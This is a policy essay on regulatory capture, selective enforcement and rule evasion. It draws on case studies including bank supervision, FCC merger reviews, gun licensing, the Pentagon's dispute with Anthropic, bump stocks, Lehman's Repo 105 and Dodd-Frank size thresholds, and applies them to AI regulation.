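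Bank supervisors show a similar pattern. According to Cochrane (2014), *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used more than 35,000 CVs that current and former regulators had posted online. More people moved in both directions between banks and regulators when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues preferred an explanation they called "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn complicated rules and banks pay for that knowledge. The CVs show only when people moved, so they can't rule out a favour in any particular case.

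The schooling account is awkward for supporters of rules because, if knowing complicated rules earns officials a good salary later, they have a motive to make the rules complicated. Banning moves to industry would remove that motive but make recruitment harder. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who began work in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who began in 2008. The EU's AI Office already pays far less than the companies it oversees, and would probably lose some of its best applicants if it barred them from ever working for a developer afterwards.

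### Campaign money and telephone prices

In 1996 Congress told US states to open local telephone service to competition. New companies could rent the copper wires that ran from the existing company's exchange to each customer, and a state commission set the rent. By law the rent was supposed to reflect costs, but it varied much more than costs plausibly could. At the end of 2002 renting a wire cost less than $3 a month in central Chicago and more than $12 in Houston.

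De Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, asked whether campaign contributions explained some of the difference. In a 2005 draft, they describe collecting data on more than 53,000 contributions, worth over $22 million, from old and new telephone companies to state legislators. They compared each state with itself over three election cycles, which removed the effect of lasting differences between states, such as geography. When the new companies' share of the contributions rose by 10 percentage points, the rent fell by about 4% of its average. Contributions from the previous cycle made no clear difference, so companies seem to have got results quickly.

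Both sides wanted the price to move in their favour, and both made contributions. The result shows one group of companies gaining at another's expense, which isn't quite the same as an industry gaining at the public's. Other explanations are also possible. A state might have become friendlier to competition for an unrelated reason, and the new companies might have given more there because they expected to do well. De Figueiredo and Edwards tested for this, but partly with a measure they had built from the contributions, which weakens the check. They calculated that omitted factors would have to matter more than five times as much as those they included to explain away the result.

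Other research makes it risky to generalise. A Cato Institute brief on work by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and a co-author reports that, on average, companies gain little when a candidate they supported wins. That could be true even if money matters in a few decisions, such as setting the rent for a telephone wire, where a great deal depends on one number and few voters are watching.

Supporters of rules and supporters of standards can both cite the telephone study in the argument about AI. The requirement that the rent "reflect costs" is a standard, and it left the commissions room to favour one party, as supporters of rules would predict. But the companies gave the money to legislators, who influence a commission through its budget, its appointments and their own questions. If the legislators had set the rent themselves by a fixed rule, the companies would have been giving money to the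 people who wrote the rule.

### How AI companies influence policy

AI companies have been trying to influence officials. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the US rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures measure how much companies lobbied but don't show whether the lobbying worked.

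Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies persuade politicians that regulation would hand victory to China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in ten, and withholding information or releasing only what looked good in nine. Most of the experts still did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that Stigler's followers usually stress.

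Several of the experts' examples support the view that companies try to influence how rules are written. An expert at a European think tank described attempts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute thresholds. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more and can produce more statistics than anyone else. A precise rule gives them many technical details to contest. But a supervisor who has to judge a company's safety case is at the same disadvantage with every new model.

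Companies can also influence the law by acting before it exists. Experts told Wei and colleagues that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had in effect set the agenda for regulators. SB 53 later required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading ones were already doing. That could be capture, or a sensible legislature copying a good practice. The interviews can't settle such questions because they record the opinions of informed observers. They also took place before the US, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so they couldn't cover enforcement.

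*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, tried to count what companies do by examining 100 news stories from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The study found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common was the spread of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". The number measures how often journalists reported such behaviour around these events, but not how many decisions changed as a result. Some people who say that regulation stifles innovation also sincerely believe it.

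*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because AI changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies would also try to influence a central regulator, and might want rules that are too strict, because AI threatens their incomes. Capture could therefore lead to rules that are either too lax or too strict, which makes it harder to recognise from the outcome alone.

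### Who saw the federal framework, and who changed jobs

The White House's framework for reviewing models before release is an example of unequal access to officials. Stan reports that the administration showed it to selected technology companies in August 2026 but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read the terms can plan its next release around them and suggest changes, which competitors who haven't seen them cannot do.

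The unequal access may have an innocent explanation. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, so officials may have consulted only the companies it would cover. Regulators also need to ask developers whether a testing schedule is practical. Neither reason explains why the text had to stay secret once it was finished. Unequal access amounts to capture only if the favoured companies got terms that harmed the public, and outsiders can't check that without reading the terms. Publishing a draft would at least have let the other developers object.

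People also move between policy work and the companies. Ziosi and colleagues list where contributors to their report on SB 53 now work. Besides Cuéllar, who went to Anthropic, they include Dean Ball, an adviser on the report who has since joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen, who moved from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. All three worked at universities or think tanks when they contributed, so none was a regulator judging a future employer. Their moves show how few people know this subject well. The SEC and bank studies give little reason to expect such people to be soft on developers, but both covered established agencies with hundreds or thousands of staff, and one person's loyalties could matter much more in an office of 36.

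### What evidence would settle the question?

The bank and telephone studies give good reason to think that officials with discretion respond to pressures unrelated to the law's purpose. They don't show that rules would be less affected by such pressures. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same companies as they lobbied over both a precise rule and officials' judgements, and compare how much the lobbying changed each.

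AI regulators could start collecting this evidence now. Two bodies with different ties to industry, such as the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, could test the same models without seeing each other's results. If one body's assessments were consistently milder and later incidents supported the other's, that would suggest leniency of the kind found in state bank examiners. Regulators could also record every case they closed without action and who closed it. Researchers could then check whether officials who later joined developers had dropped more cases than their colleagues, which was not possible in the SEC study.

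Legislatures could help test whether companies capture the writing of rules by publishing each draft alongside the changes companies asked for and the evidence they gave. If opponents of rules are right, thresholds and exemptions will keep moving towards what the companies wanted, even where their evidence later proves wrong. If supporters are right, the drafts will move less. Once a rule is in force, lobbying should also have little effect on fixed duties, such as a 15-day reporting deadline, and much more on judgements about whether a safeguard is adequate. There are too few frontier developers for the kind of statistical study that is possible with thousands of banks, so researchers would have to rely mostly on the records of individual cases.

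## Is discretion used against some firms and not others?

The state examiners who rated banks too leniently favored many banks. Selective enforcement hurts one firm and spares a similar one. It is hard to prove because every agency has to choose which firms to pursue. For example, if the shops that display the opposition's posters also draw the most complaints, an inspector who follows complaints will visit the same shops as one who targets the opposition.

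The most direct check is to compare how similar cases were treated. In the 1880s San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get a permit, and let its board of supervisors grant or refuse permits as it pleased. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of roughly 80 non-Chinese applicants. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court found discrimination largely on the basis of those numbers. Modern claims are harder to win. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court held that defendants who allege selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors did not prosecute people in similar situations before they can demand the prosecutors' files, even though such evidence would often be in those files.

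An agency's reasons also help show whether it singled out a firm, especially if officials wrote them before they decided and would accept them in similar cases. If a firm's treatment changes after an election or a public quarrel while its conduct stays the same, politics is a plausible cause. But a new government may honestly disagree with the last one about a law's purpose, and a firm that quarrels with officials may also have done something that worries them.

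### Permits to carry a gun

Until 2022 New York gave most people a licence to carry a concealed handgun only if they could show "proper cause", which the state's courts took to mean a special need for self-protection. California asked for "good cause" and let each county sheriff or police chief decide what that meant. In Sacramento a general wish for self-defence could be enough, while San Francisco issued almost no permits. Differences like these may reflect honest disagreement about guns. Other refusals are harder to defend, such as the one Martin Luther King Jr. received from local officials in Alabama when he applied for a permit in 1956, after his house had been bombed.

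Officials also sold permits. In 2016 federal prosecutors charged Alex Lichtenstein, a Brooklyn man, with bribing officers in the New York police licence division. He had boasted of obtaining about 150 gun licences, and he charged some customers as much as $18,000. Several officers later pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted a lawyer who had given one of them gifts, including an expensive watch, in return for help with clients' applications.

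In Santa Clara County, California, prosecutors alleged that senior staff of Sheriff Laurie Smith held back permits until applicants offered something in return. In one alleged deal, Apple's security staff would get four permits in exchange for a donation of iPads worth about $70,000. A civil jury found Smith guilty of corruption and misconduct in November 2022, days after she resigned. The accusations included favouring donors and other prominent people while neglecting ordinary residents' applications, and that comparison matters more than the gifts because it includes the treatment of people who had nothing to offer.

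Precise criteria would have given honest applicants a firmer basis for challenging a refusal, but they would not have prevented all of this. Some of the New York bribes bought speed or a careless background check, which an official can sell under any system that requires checks.

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's proper-cause requirement by six votes to three. It based the decision on the text and history of the constitutional right to bear arms, not on a finding of corruption. The majority counted 43 states that had to issue a permit to anyone who met set conditions, and six states, plus Washington DC, that let officials refuse applicants who showed no special need. The Court left the 43 states' systems in place, but warned that long waits or very high fees could also deny people their rights. New York soon passed a new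 law requiring "good moral character". A federal appeals court has largely let that requirement stand, so the state's licensing officers still have to interpret a vague phrase.

### Gun dealers under an unchanged statute

Gun dealers need a federal licence, which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) may revoke if a dealer "willfully" breaks the law. The bureau can normally inspect each dealer only once a year without a warrant, and it rarely has the staff to inspect them that often. There were some 80,000 licensed businesses in the 2022 financial year, and the bureau made about 7,000 inspections, a rate at which visiting every business once would take more than 11 years.

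Inspectors often found violations but seldom closed a business. In 2019 the bureau revoked licences after fewer than 1% of its inspections. Many violations were paperwork errors, for which a warning may well have been enough. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced "zero tolerance" for five serious violations, including selling to someone barred from owning a gun, skipping a background check and refusing an inspection. A dealer who wilfully committed any of them would lose its licence, barring exceptional circumstances.

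| Financial year | Licences revoked |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 |
| 2022 | 90 |
| 2023 | 157 |

The rise partly reflects a low starting point, because the pandemic had reduced inspections. But revocations nearly sextupled from 2021 to 2023, although Congress had not changed the grounds for revoking a licence. The Trump administration repealed the policy in April 2025, saying it had punished law-abiding dealers for minor errors.

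This is poor evidence of selective enforcement in the strict sense, because the 2021 policy was public, applied to every dealer, and reduced local officials' freedom to forgive a favoured shop. Voters had also elected governments with different views on guns. But the consequences of a record-keeping mistake still depended heavily on who was president, and a dealer had to decide how much to spend on avoiding one. An AI developer would face the same uncertainty under a statute that let each administration decide how seriously to take a breach.

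### The public interest test in telecom

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a much broader power. Under the Communications Act of 1934, companies that want to transfer a broadcasting or telephone licence must persuade the commission that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". Most large telecom and media mergers involve such a transfer. A competition authority that wants to block a merger has to sue and prove harm, but the FCC can withhold approval. Its 180-day target for a decision is informal. It can also send a case to an administrative judge for a hearing, and the delay alone may lead the companies to abandon the merger.

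Merging companies therefore offer concessions, some of which have little to do with the merger. When AT&T bought BellSouth in 2006, it promised to bring 3,000 outsourced jobs back to the US. When Comcast took control of NBCUniversal in 2011, it agreed to sell cheap internet access to poor households. Many people benefited from Comcast's promise, but Comcast made it because it needed approval, and Congress had not required every internet company to do the same.

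Both parties have used the power. In 2023, under a Democratic chair, the commission's staff sent Standard General's proposed purchase of the broadcaster Tegna to a hearing on whether it would cut newsroom jobs and raise television prices. The buyer's financing expired before the hearing could finish.

Four cases from January 2025 allow a closer comparison. Shortly before leaving office, the commission's Democratic chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed three complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations and a petition against renewing the licence of a Fox station in Philadelphia. Days later, under the new Republican chair, Brendan Carr, the commission revived all three complaints, saying their dismissal had been premature, but left the Fox petition dismissed. The Fox petition differed from the complaints in that it relied largely on false claims about the 2020 election aired on Fox's cable channel,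 which needs no broadcast licence. But the commission did not publicly explain why the other three dismissals were premature and this one was not.

While they waited for approval that year, companies also changed policies that the administration disliked. Verizon ended its diversity programmes and got permission to buy Frontier a day later. Skydance, which was buying CBS's parent, Paramount, promised to have no such programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC approved the deal in July, about three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. Carr said the settlement had nothing to do with the review.

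In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr criticised remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said the matter could be handled "the easy way or the hard way". Two large owners of ABC stations dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for several days. One of those owners, Nexstar, needed FCC approval for a merger. In January 2026 the commission's staff warned that television talk shows might have to give rival political candidates equal time. The equal-time law also covers radio, where conservative hosts dominate, but the warning was aimed at television.

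Carr argues in his defence that broadcasters use public airwaves under licences that require them to serve the public interest, a duty that cable channels and podcasts don't have. In his view, earlier commissions neglected a duty Congress had imposed, and the national networks had gained too much power over local stations. The legal duty is real, but "public interest" is so broad that it can justify either reviving a complaint or dismissing it. It therefore does little to show whether the commission would have treated a friendlier network the same way.

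### Reputation risk in banking

US bank supervisors long considered "reputation risk", which the Federal Reserve described in 1995 as the chance that bad publicity, true or not, would make a bank lose customers or money. An examiner could raise it about almost any unpopular client. Gun dealers, payday lenders and later cryptocurrency firms complained that supervisors were using it to push banks into dropping them. Supervisors' conversations with banks are confidential, so a customer who lost an account could rarely find out whether the bank or an official had made the decision.

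One dispute became public because in 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers in writing to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it cut ties with the group. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

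The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve announced in 2025 that they would stop examining banks for reputation risk, and worked into 2026 on rules to make this binding. The agencies argued that reputation risk was subjective, did little to predict bank failures, and let examiners act on their own opinions of lawful businesses. An executive order of August 2025 also required them to stop using the concept.

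Opponents of the change point out that a bank can fail because customers lose confidence in it. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023. A supervisor who can't mention reputation may have to wait until the damage appears in deposits or earnings. Banks also close accounts for their own reasons, such as the cost of checking for money laundering, so the complaints don't show how often officials were responsible. The agencies could have let supervisors keep warning banks about reputation when deposits were threatened, but banned such warnings over customers' politics or lawful trades. That would have left more to supervisors' judgement, but someone would have had to make sure they followed the limit in confidential meetings.

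### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Frontier AI now has a dispute of this kind, and Anthropic, unlike most bank customers, could have a court review the government's reasons. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had not previously treated these bans as a security risk. While the bans were in force, the department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

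Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them until 5 pm on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If they refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed on 3 March.

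The government's written case was a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company wanted a veto over military operations and might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

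The department has a serious argument that an army relying on a supplier's software has good reason to care whether the supplier will object halfway through a mission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that judges had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". That concern would justify choosing another supplier. Anthropic never disputed this and had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

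It is harder to explain why the department went further than ending its own contracts. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed at the appeal hearing how unpredictable such models are. Every developer's models are unpredictable, so this can't explain why officials labelled only Anthropic. Anthropic differed from other developers in its refusal of a contract term and its public criticism, and only the refusal is relevant to whether the military could depend on Claude.

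### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the designation under the older law, passed in 2010, was unlawful. She relied heavily on the timing of events. Hegseth had announced the result on a Friday, and Michael wrote the risk assessment the following Monday. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how the government might use its new Mythos model.

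The government's reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it could not reach or alter a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before installing it. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that the stated reasons looked like a pretext.

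The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion from Lin in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), ruling two to one on 25 September that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discounted one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, because Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

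| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" (2010 law) | "Any person" (2018 law) |
| Is a bad motive needed? | The law targets covert sabotage, and honest bargaining doesn't count | No |
| Notice only after the decision | Unlawful, and it might have changed the result | Harmless, because Anthropic argued its case later and lost |
| Milder measures | Officials called them unavailable but showed no sign of having considered them | The secretary could choose a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into each use |
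| Reason for the exclusion | Largely Anthropic's criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the courts were applying different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The majority held that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". But the majority disagreed with Lin about why the government had acted.

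Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling gives every AI developer that sells to the military a reason to drop safeguards that officials dislike, even if officials never designate another company.

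Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Meanwhile the label under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

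The dispute makes it easier to suspect a political motive for the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a different department imposed those controls, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 less than two weeks later.

### Reasons, deadlines and judges

Written reasons were useful in the California case mainly because they were dated, so Lin could compare the memo with Hegseth's announcement, Michael's emails and the government's later arguments. Reasons are much less useful if officials may write them after deciding. In his notices to Congress, Hegseth asserted that no milder measure was available, as the 2010 law required him to determine, but he left out the discussion of alternatives that it also required. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote it instead. A statute on AI releases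 could require evidence on whether milder measures are available, and require that it come from someone with no stake in the outcome.

Deadlines matter because a company can lose most of what it is trying to protect while it waits for a decision. The 2018 law lets officials postpone notice in an emergency and then give it "as soon as practicable". Anthropic received the department's supporting materials on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, citing an active military conflict. Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June, and the court ruled on 25 September, 205 days after Anthropic first received notice. A frontier model may be out of date by then. If emergency bans had a time limit, the government would bear the consequences of such delays instead of the company.

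Judges can protect a company only as far as the statute allows. Lin could enforce a limit because the statute said "adversary", but the D.C. Circuit had much less to hold the secretary to under the words "any person". So even people who want officials to decide on each model individually have reason to accept part of the case for precise rules. Congress could leave the technical judgement to officials, but narrowly define the conduct that allows them to act and exclude a company's public statements as grounds.

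None of this helps a company that gives in. Verizon and Skydance got their approvals and had no reason to sue, so no judge considered whether the FCC could have demanded what they offered. A developer waiting to release a model would be under similar pressure, and its concessions might never become public. A law could require agencies to publish any promise a developer makes while its release is under review and to identify the legal duty the promise serves.

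Whenever an agency restricted a model, it could also explain why it had not restricted the closest competing model. Bank regulators could hardly do that for thousands of banks, but an AI agency would need to compare perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, and it would already have most of their test results.

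## Do firms meet the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose?

A precise rule protects a firm from a hostile official, but it also lets the firm see exactly what to avoid. Opponents of bright-line rules expect firms to use that knowledge to redesign a product so that the rule's wording no longer covers it, or to stay just below the threshold at which duties begin. Either may be legal, and neither always defeats the rule's purpose. A factory does what legislators wanted if it cuts its smoke to just under a legal limit, but not if it sends the same smoke up two chimneys that are each under the limit.

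### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. A semi-automatic gun reloads itself but fires only one shot for each pull of the trigger. Many hunting rifles work this way, so legislators had to distinguish the guns they wanted to ban from the rest. They banned 18 models by name and added a test based on features. A rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two of five features: a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash hider (or a threaded barrel to take one) and a grenade launcher. Pistols and shotguns had their own lists.

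These features had little to do with how the guns worked, as Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) explain in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, an evaluation for the Justice Department. Colt sold a version of its AR-15 rifle without the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet mount. The rifle kept its pistol grip, because the law allowed one feature, and still took the large magazines made for the banned version. Intratec removed two parts from its TEC-9 pistol and called the result the AB-10, for "after ban". An early draft of the law would have covered "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies, but legislators dropped that phrase to win wider support.

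Both sides of the debate over the assault weapons ban used the redesigns as evidence. The Violence Policy Center, which wanted a stronger law, estimated in *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004) that gunmakers had sold more than a million "post-ban" weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, opponents of the ban argued that the listed features had always been largely cosmetic.

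The production figures that Koper and colleagues collected show that redesign worked much better for rifles than for pistols. The figures include the legal versions sold after the ban:

| Change in US production | Assault pistols | AR-15-type rifles |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 to 1993–94 | +69% | +81% |
| 1993–94 to 1996–97 | −80% | −51% |
| 1996–97 to 1999–2000 | −35% | +156% |

Production of all handguns also fell after 1994, though less sharply. Buyers of assault pistols seem to have cared about the missing features, while rifle buyers readily accepted the substitutes. In six cities, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72% after the ban, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols, with no clear fall for rifles. The ban therefore did more than its critics often acknowledge, but most studies had found assault weapons in only about 2% of gun crimes before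 it.

The 1994 law also banned magazines holding more than ten rounds. This rule was just as precise and much harder to design around, because a magazine's capacity lets someone fire many shots without reloading. But legislators weakened it by exempting existing magazines. The country had about 25 million of these, and importers brought in another 4.7 million old ones between 1995 and 2000. Criminal use of guns with large magazines held steady or rose in the four cities studied, at least through the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence, though they thought it was too early to reach a final conclusion.

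### Bump stocks

Sometimes a new product falls outside wording that legislators chose decades earlier. Since 1934 US law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth while the shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the barrel forward with the other hand. Each shot drives the rifle back, which releases the trigger, and the forward push then presses the trigger against the finger again. An ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute with an AR-15, and 400 to 800 with a bump stock. A military M16 fires 700 to 950.

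ATF, the federal firearms bureau, decided more than ten times, under several administrations, that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. One maker advertised its product as the closest a buyer could get to "full auto and still be legal". In October 2017 a gunman with bump stocks killed 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas. Bills to ban the devices failed in Congress, and in 2018 the bureau reversed its position and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them or face prosecution. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued.

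In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that each shot is a separate "function" of the trigger, because the trigger must be released and reset before every shot, however quickly that happens. Congress could have defined a machine gun by its rate of fire, but it had not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the shooter's action is what matters, and the shooter pulls the trigger once and keeps pushing forward. She thought the ruling let manufacturers get around the ban that Congress had plainly intended.

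Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority about the wording and largely with the dissent about the purpose. He had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he said that only Congress could change the text, and that it might already have done so if ATF had kept to its earlier view. An agency that stretches an old rule to cover a new danger can delay the amendment needed to address it. It can also be unfair to people who relied on the old reading, since owners had bought their bump stocks after ATF repeatedly said they were legal.

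A definition based on rate of fire would have covered bump stocks, but it could also have banned ordinary rifles. The majority pointed out that a skilled shooter can reach similar speeds by "bump firing" an unmodified rifle by hand. To avoid such a ban, legislators would have had to decide whose speed counts. AI regulators face the same difficulty when they define a model by what it can do, because that depends on who is using it and with what tools.

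### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Banks often borrow cash for a few days through a repurchase agreement, or repo. The bank hands over bonds and promises to buy them back shortly afterwards for slightly more than it received. Everyone treats this as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and the debt appears beside them. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, found a way to report some of these loans as sales. It worked like this:

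1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 it borrowed, and agreed to take them back in about seven to ten days.
2. It recorded a sale. The bonds left the balance sheet, and $100 of cash and a $5 claim, for the right to buy back $105 of bonds for $100, replaced them. It recorded no debt.
3. It used the cash to pay off other debts, which reduced both its assets and its liabilities.
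4. It published its quarterly figures.
5. A few days later it borrowed money elsewhere, repaid the $100 with interest and put the bonds back on its books.

Investors were watching Lehman's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital. An invented bank with $400 billion of assets and $20 billion of capital shows why the accounting mattered:

| | Assets | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
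| Before borrowing | $400bn | $20bn | 20 |
| Borrows $50bn by ordinary repo and repays other debt | $400bn | $20bn | 20 |
| Borrows $50bn by Repo 105 and repays other debt | $350bn | $20bn | 17.5 |

The bank owes the same amount in every row. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported the bankruptcy examiner's finding that Lehman removed about $39 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of 2007, $49 billion a quarter later and $50 billion the quarter after that. Lehman's internal limit at the start of 2008 was $25 billion. In April 2008 Bart McDade, a senior executive, called the practice "another drug we r on" and wanted it capped.

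The extra $5 mattered because of an accounting standard called FAS 140. A firm could record a sale only if it had given up control of the bonds, and it kept control if the cash it received would cover substantially all of the cost of replacing them. Applying this test took judgement, according to the standard, which gave loans where the cash and the bonds were within about 2% of each other in value as an example of firms clearly keeping control. Lehman treated the 2% almost as a boundary and exceeded it by providing additional bonds, which its lenders usually hadn't asked for. It also needed a lawyer's opinion that the deals were true sales. It could not get one under American law, so it got one in London under English law and sent American bonds through its London subsidiary.

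The accounting standard behind Repo 105 was only partly a rule, and Lehman did more than exploit its wording, although the case is often used to show the weakness of rules. Lehman told investors that it treated repos as loans and never disclosed the exceptions. The examiner concluded that there was enough evidence to sue over misleading reports whether or not the accounting technically complied with FAS 140, which he did not decide. A broad duty not to mislead investors could therefore be used against conduct that the detailed standard might have allowed, though only after the bank had failed. Supervision did not help much either, because the SEC staff monitoring Lehman didn't know about Repo 105.

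### Banks that stayed below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected US banks to new regulation once their assets reached $10 billion, including annual stress tests, a cap on debit-card fees and oversight by a consumer protection agency. Further regulation applied from $50 billion. Some banks stopped growing just short of $10 billion. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets. Before the Act, 25 of 167 such cases (15%) crossed $10 billion and stayed above it for a year. After the Act, 16 of 217 (7%) did.

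Slow growth after the financial crisis could have caused some of this. But then banks should also have bunched at other sizes, and Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found no such bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, or at the two legal thresholds before the Act. They then used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. Suppose a bank would naturally grow to *A* but stops at the threshold *T*. In their model it gives up this share of its profits:

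1 − (1 + ln(*A*/*T*)) ÷ (*A*/*T*)

A bank stops growing at the threshold *T* if the profit it gives up is smaller than the cost of complying. The pattern of bank sizes implied that the largest bank willing to hold back would otherwise have had $10.97 billion in assets, or 1.097 times *T*. Staying at *T* loses that bank about 0.41% of its annual profits, so compliance must cost about that much. The extra duties at $50 billion cost another 0.11%, bringing the total for a $50 billion bank to $4.16 million a year, or the pay of about 52 compliance officers. Surveys, mostly of the banks themselves, had put the cost at between 0.9% and 9.9%.

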